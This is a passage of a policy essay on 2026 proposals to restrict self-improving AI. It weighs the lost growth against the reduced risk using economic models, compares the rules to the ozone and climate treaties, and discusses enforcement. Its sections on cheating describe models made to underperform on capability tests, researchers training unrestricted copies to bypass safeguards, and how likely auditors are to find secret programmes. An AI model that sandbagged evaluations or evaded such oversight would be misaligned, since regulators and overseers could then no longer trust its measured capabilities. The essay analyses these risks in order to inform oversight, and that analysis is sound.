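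The advantage would shrink if China built enough chips of its own, or if better algorithms let its developers do the same research with fewer chips. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the American lead may be widening because American companies use AI to speed up their research. If so, part of the lead that would let the United States slow down depends on the automation a rule would restrict.

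## Proposals to restrict self-improving AI, and whether a small cost would let them last

In autumn 2026, politicians, campaigners and national leaders proposed several ways to keep AI development under human control, ranging from monitoring some uses of AI in AI research to banning them. Governments might find such restrictions easy to keep if society as a whole lost little growth. But even then, a company or country can lose a great deal by obeying a rule that others do not.

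### What the proposals would reserve for people

Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act would ban self-improving models and models that independently change their core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. Companies would have to wait for federal safeguards and get approval from a new agency, according to Stan. The agency would license advanced models, and independent auditors would work inside every leading company. If the ban covers only what AI does without people, it is close to a direction rule for AI research. By the end of September, Khanna had shared only a summary, so the bill's exact definition of self-improvement was not public.

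On 21 September, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of Finland. The signatories want AI to stay under "human direction, oversight and control", with mandatory testing before deployment and perhaps an international institution to verify that companies follow common standards. The call is not legally binding, and the published list of signatories includes neither the United States nor China. The call does not mention self-improvement or reserve any research task for people. Testing before deployment could also come too late, because a company can use a model in its own research long before releasing it.

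The civil society statement of 24 September addresses this gap. AI Safety Connect, the French AI safety centre CeSIA and The Future Society organised it, and 22 organisations had signed it by 28 September. The signatories want companies to demonstrate safety before using their most capable systems internally. Companies now set and judge their own limits on self-improvement, and the signatories want governments to turn these into a common threshold that independent experts verify. They do not say where the threshold should be or which decisions people would still make.

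Ban RSI, a protest campaign named after the abbreviation for recursive self-improvement, has a more specific plan. Large AI companies could keep using today's AI in AI research but nothing more powerful, except for safety research that clearly did not make AI more capable. The campaign would prefer an international treaty, but no government has adopted its plan. About a hundred people joined its protest outside Anthropic's offices on 19 November, the day the company's shares began trading.

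California may act sooner than Congress. On 7 December, State Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, with Attorney General Rob Bonta as a sponsor. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill would cap the share of computing power that the largest developers devote to self-improvement. Developers would also have to wait before using a new model internally to train others. A state agency would adjust the cap and the waiting period every quarter. The cap would slow the work without stopping it, although KTVU's *California senator introduces 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes the wider package as a temporary moratorium.

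Another bill in Congress, from Senator Bernie Sanders, would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, according to MeriTalk. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) said the bill's support was unclear. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which has backers in both parties, would only track how far AI is automating its own development, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

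### Would a ban leave today's pace unchanged?

Ban RSI expects AI progress to continue at the "current brisk pace" under its plan. This is doubtful, because part of today's pace comes from each new model speeding up research on the next.

The model by Cunningham and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how large that part is. With the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's engineers reported, each point of progress leads to about 0.59 of another. The ban would remove this feedback and eventually make development 59% slower, or 29% slower if computing power counts for half of research effort. The slowdown would be gradual because companies would keep the tools they already have.

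A ban on fully autonomous research would probably lose much less for now. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents tried to discover a new training technique without help. The experiment compared their results with those of a recent technique that human researchers had developed and the agents had never seen. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of that technique's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The experiment tested against only one technique, and agents that are bad at inventing techniques may still be good at improving existing ones.

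### Where ordinary AI development ends

In August 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research organisation, began a project on how to recognise and control self-improvement in AI. It is funded by an $875,000 grant from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI. The Institute for Security and Technology says in its announcement, *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), that there are no agreed signals for when to monitor a company more closely or pause its work. It expects self-improvement to emerge through many small advances in models and the software around them, so there may be no obvious day on which a ban should take effect.

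A restriction could define "recursive self-improvement" as full automation. Britain's AI Security Institute notes in its *Technical primer* that people often use the term for AI development that needs no human intervention. The institute calls the growing delegation of research to AI "AI R&D automation". A ban on full automation would be easy to evade, because a company could have someone approve a long list of experiments once a month.

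A broad definition has the opposite problem of covering too much. Ban RSI defines self-improvement as AI doing the work of building more powerful AI, which already happens at every leading company, so its plan limits the AI's ability instead of regulating the human role. The two approaches can give opposite answers, as the table shows for Khanna's ban (as summarised) and Ban RSI's plan.

| Work on a new model | Khanna's ban | Ban RSI's plan |
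|---|---|---|
| An engineer uses today's AI to write training code | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| An engineer uses a more powerful AI to write it | Probably allowed | Banned |
| Today's AI chooses, runs and judges experiments alone | Probably banned | Allowed |
| A person approves a monthly list of experiments by a more powerful AI | Unclear | Banned |

Ban RSI's plan therefore allows autonomous research by today's AI, but any stronger model it produced could not be used for that research. This breaks the feedback loop without requiring anyone to judge how much human direction is enough. Regulators would still have to decide which models are more powerful than today's. The campaign suggests judging this by the Epoch Capabilities Index and cost, and accepts that this works only if companies don't make their models underperform on the tests.

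Limits on computing power are easier to express as a number, but the law still has to define which uses count. A company might use 5% of its computing power to run AI agents and another 60% on experiments that those agents start. A 20% cap would not affect this company if it covered only the agents, but if it also covered the experiments, the company would have to cut its combined computing use for both by more than two thirds.

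The waiting period in the California bill may be the easiest to check, because it depends mainly on dates. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling at its current rate, a three-month wait would limit researchers to AI that can handle tasks a little over half as long as the newest model can.

Even a precise rule might cover only one route to faster progress. *Recursive self improvement is three different things*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that people use the term for at least three processes, which differ in speed and in how easily outsiders can observe them. In one, which is already under way, developers get more out of an existing model by giving it better software for dividing up and coordinating tasks. A rule about training new models would not cover this process.

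### The case against restriction

In November 2026 President Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations*. A state law could also face a federal challenge, because in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to contest state AI laws in court.

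Some critics doubt that the danger is as near as campaigners believe. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) calls recursive self-improvement a speculative concept and an intelligence explosion one of the promises of the AI boom. Salvaggio also points out that Anthropic commissioned METR's partly redacted assessment, which appeared shortly before the company's shares went on sale. This is good reason to be cautious about the measured acceleration, but it doesn't show that the feedback is weak. If the feedback is weak, a ban would sacrifice little.

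Competition from China is a harder objection, because a national ban could give developers in other countries the lead. Ban RSI replies that somebody has to take the first step and that China can already steal American advances. According to the campaign, a small start-up hacked Anthropic's internal messaging system in only 12 hours. If American secrets are that easy to steal, faster research may protect the American lead less than it appears to. The argument is weaker if a rival develops its own methods.

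Supporters of restriction also want it to cover China. Khanna's bill would have the administration seek enforceable agreements and use export controls to deter dangerous development abroad. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) calls for investment in hardware that could verify compliance with a future deal between China and the United States.

### How much growth to give up for safety

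Whether a restriction is worthwhile depends on both the growth it sacrifices and the risk it removes. Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) compares the two in a simple model, in which every year of using powerful AI makes people permanently richer but carries some chance of human extinction. Society should keep using the AI as long as:

**extra growth per year ÷ yearly risk of extinction > value of a year of life**

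Jones assumes that people today value one more year of life about as much as six years of consumption.

In the main example, AI raises growth by 10 percentage points a year and carries a 1% yearly risk. The ratio of added growth to risk is 10, so society should start using AI. If the yearly risk were 2%, the ratio would be 5, and society should not use the AI at all.

When to stop depends on *risk aversion*, which in this model describes how quickly extra income loses value. With a risk aversion of 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being. With 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and with 3, a quarter as much.

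| Risk aversion | Years of using AI | Income at the end (today = 1) | Total risk of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 2% |

Risk aversion matters so much because people who are already rich gain little from more income but would still lose their lives in a catastrophe. If income doubles, the value of a year of life rises from 6 years of consumption to 6.7 when risk aversion is 1, to 13 when it is 2, and to 25.5 when it is 3. At a risk aversion of 2, well-being has an upper limit, so even an instant jump to infinite income would not justify a risk of catastrophe above 14%.

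Longer lives can justify much larger risks. If AI halved the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, and people otherwise discounted the future by 1% a year, the expected value of a life would rise by a third. People would accept a 25% risk of extinction in exchange, even if their incomes never grew. Jones stresses that extra years of life, unlike extra income, don't become less valuable as people get more of them. How much growth people would give up for safety therefore depends on whether the lost research would have produced mostly consumer goods or cures. A rule that let autonomous AI do medical research would lose fewer cures.

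A rule that slows growth slightly needs to reduce the risk of extinction only a little to be worthwhile. At today's value of life, giving up 0.2 percentage points of growth a year is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly risk of extinction by 0.03 percentage points. Giving up RAND's average gap of 3.8 points requires a reduction of about 0.6 points. The formula cannot settle whether to adopt a rule, because nobody can measure such risks anywhere near this precisely.

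### Waiting to learn about the danger

In Jones's simple model, the risk is known. Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) considers a society that doesn't know whether a technology is dangerous but can learn from experience. Industries can adopt the technology at different times, and some may be unable to give it up after a disaster.

A simplified example shows how this leads to a cut-off. An industry would gain $10 billion a year from AI, but if the AI is dangerous, there is a 20% chance each year of a disaster that would cost $100 billion. The expected annual loss is $20 billion times the probability that the AI is dangerous, so adoption makes sense only once that probability is below 50%. If the disaster would cost $200 billion, the cut-off is 25%.

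Each year of safe use elsewhere lowers the probability that the AI is dangerous. If that probability starts at 80%, the first industry should adopt the AI after about six years without a disaster, and the second after about 11. Acemoglu and Lensman likewise find that adoption should usually start slowly, with the least dangerous uses, and speed up later.

They also find that faster growth in a technology's productivity can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. If the damage would be permanent and grow with productivity, its present value at a 6% discount rate is 25 times the first year's damage when growth is 2% (1 ÷ (0.06 − 0.02)), and 50 times when growth is 4%. Adopting a year earlier brings only one more year of benefits. This calculation does not involve risk aversion.

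In this model, companies would adopt AI too early because they don't bear the full damage. A uniform tax on AI would usually not correct this, since the danger differs between industries. A limit on self-improving AI fits the argument well if AI research is the most dangerous use of AI, because it would delay that use and let other uses go ahead.

But society may learn little about self-improvement from the ordinary use of AI. Ten years of safe use in insurance offices would provide almost no evidence about what happens when AI designs its own successor. The evidence needed to lift the limit would have to come from safety research or small, closely supervised trials, and a government that funded neither could wait indefinitely without learning much.

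### Two environmental agreements

Jones's planner decides for everyone, whereas governments mostly weigh their own country's costs and benefits. Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) argues that these national calculations explain why the United States supported the Montreal Protocol but rejected the Kyoto Protocol.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from skin cancer. According to the official estimates that Sunstein uses, the protocol would bring the United States benefits of about $3.6 trillion at a cost of $21 billion. Even if no other country had taken part, the benefits to the United States would have been about $1.4 trillion, or 65 times the cost.

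The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which required rich countries to limit greenhouse gases. One estimate that Sunstein cites put the protocol's benefits to the United States at $12 billion and its cost at $325 billion. China and India had no binding limits, so the United States would have paid a large share of the cost for a small reduction in warming.

A limit on self-improving AI could resemble either agreement. By Jones's formula, a US rule that removed a 1% yearly risk of extinction would justify giving up as much as six percentage points of growth a year. If foreign developers left nine tenths of that risk in place, the rule would justify giving up only 0.6 points. A Montreal-like outcome is therefore more likely if the rule slows growth only slightly, and also if it reduces the risk even when other countries don't join.

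The comparison with the Montreal Protocol fails in several ways. Scientists could estimate how many skin cancers a thinner ozone layer would cause, while estimates of catastrophe from AI are mostly expert guesses. Chemical companies were developing substitutes, which lowered the cost of the protocol over time. An AI restriction becomes more expensive as AI improves, unless safety researchers find an equally fast substitute for the restricted methods. A country that kept making the banned chemicals gained somewhat cheaper refrigerators, whereas a country that ignored an AI restriction could gain a military advantage over its neighbours.

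Air measurements can also reveal violations of the Montreal Protocol. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had unexpectedly risen, and later measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China. But no instrument can detect from a distance whether a data centre is being used to answer customers' questions or to design the next model.

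AI may be easier to control than the ozone-destroying chemicals in one respect. Millions of products used those chemicals, whereas the California bill would cover only five companies. Advanced AI also depends on specialised chips, and regulators could identify who owns them.

### Cheating and how to detect it

A rule that costs society little can still be very profitable to break. In a $30 trillion economy, losing 0.2 percentage points of growth would cost about $60 billion in the first year, or less than $200 for each American. Few voters would notice, but a company that secretly broke the rule and captured a tenth of that sum would gain $6 billion. It could gain more by taking customers from companies that obeyed, although this would add nothing to national growth.

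A rule that every competitor obeyed would avoid this, and many people in the industry say they want such coordination. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a July statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. According to Fortune, it urged the US government to support international tools for pacing AI development but did not ask any company to slow down yet. In September the heads of major AI companies asked the United Nations to set controls, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). These appeals are easier to support than a specific cap on a company's own computing power.

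A rule that binds everyone on paper still requires inspectors to find violations. *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes how little outsiders normally see of companies' work on self-improving AI. Auditors inside a company would see more, but they would also need to find violations quickly. If they had a 20% chance each month of discovering a secret research programme, it would run for five months on average, and about a quarter of such programmes would still be hidden after six months (0.8^6 ≈ 0.26). The American lead over Chinese developers may be no longer than six months. At a 50% monthly chance, the average would fall to two months, and fewer than 2% of programmes would stay hidden for six.

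Limits built into the models could support the auditors. Ban RSI suggests that companies add safeguards to stop more powerful models from helping with AI research, even inside the company, and have testers try to break those safeguards. Anthropic has already built something similar. Its documentation for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, quoted in Willison (2026), describes measures that make Claude less effective at tasks such as designing AI chips or building systems to train large models.

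This suggests such safeguards are technically possible, but Anthropic had a commercial reason to use them, because they hinder competitors. Under a ban, a company would have to restrict its own researchers, who control the model and could train an unrestricted copy. Inspectors would need to check whether the official version is safe and which version the researchers use.

### Support for a rule as its cost rises

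Public support for a rule may not depend on how much growth it sacrifices. In a 2025 survey by Gallup for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American technology policy group, 80% of US adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. The Future of Life Institute found in another 2025 poll that 64% of Americans thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe, or should never be developed.

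The Gallup result is more useful here because the question mentioned a trade-off, and because the Future of Life Institute campaigns for restrictions. But neither survey included an estimate of how much income respondents might lose or a question about a rival country racing ahead. People's support for a rule whose drawbacks they can't yet see is a weak guide to how they will vote once it delays, for example, a cancer drug.

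Jones and Tonetti's two paths suggest how long the loss of growth could stay small. On the slow path, giving up all the extra growth from AI would reduce growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year up to 2040. By Jones's formula, this would be worthwhile even if it removed only a twentieth of a 1% yearly extinction risk. On the fast path, the loss would be about 7.8 points a year, more than the six points that removing the entire risk is worth at today's incomes.

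Even on the fast path, a cautious society might eventually choose restriction. With a risk aversion of 2, removing the 1% risk would be worth the lost growth once incomes had risen by about a quarter, which would take around three years. People become more willing to give up growth for safety as their incomes rise, so a larger loss of growth doesn't always mean weaker support for restriction. This assumes that people receive the extra income and that the AI can still be restricted by then.

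Most of the proposals, including Khanna's ban and the limits that the civil society groups want, are meant to be temporary. As the lost growth increased, companies would have more reason to press the regulator to declare their systems safe early. California's quarterly adjustments would let officials loosen a cap gradually instead of abandoning it, but they would also give companies four chances a year to lobby for a higher one.
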